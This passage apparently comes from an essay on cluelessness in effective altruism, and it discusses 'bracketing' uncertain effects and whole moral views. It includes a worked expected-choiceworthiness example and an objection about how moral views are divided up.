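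The judges had doubts about who counts as a person here. Mogensen suggested using the name Twiggy for whoever would be in a certain position if we chose B. Choosing A is then sure to be worse for Twiggy, even though we don't know who that is. DiGiovanni said the essay had made him more favourable to the bottom-up version, but he doubted that the best versions of bracketing would tell us what to do. A donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we don't know how to weigh these effects against each other.

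A planner could also bracket, or set aside, whole moral views on which it is unclear whether a project is good or bad. Suppose someone has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, on which a project is worth anything from −10 to 20, and 50% in a duty-based view on which it is worth 2 on the same scale. The project's expected choiceworthiness runs from 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4 to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11, so the planner can't tell whether it is worth doing overall. If the planner brackets total utilitarianism, only the duty-based view counts and the project goes ahead. A robustness screen could likewise test each project only against views on which it is clearly good or clearly bad.

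This brings back the problem of deciding what counts as one view. In another essay from the competition, listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), Ameenah argues that bracketing moral views requires a rule for dividing them up. For example, a planner could split total utilitarianism into a part about the next 50 years and a part about everything after that. The first part might clearly count against the project, which would then fail the screen even though the planner's values and evidence had not changed.
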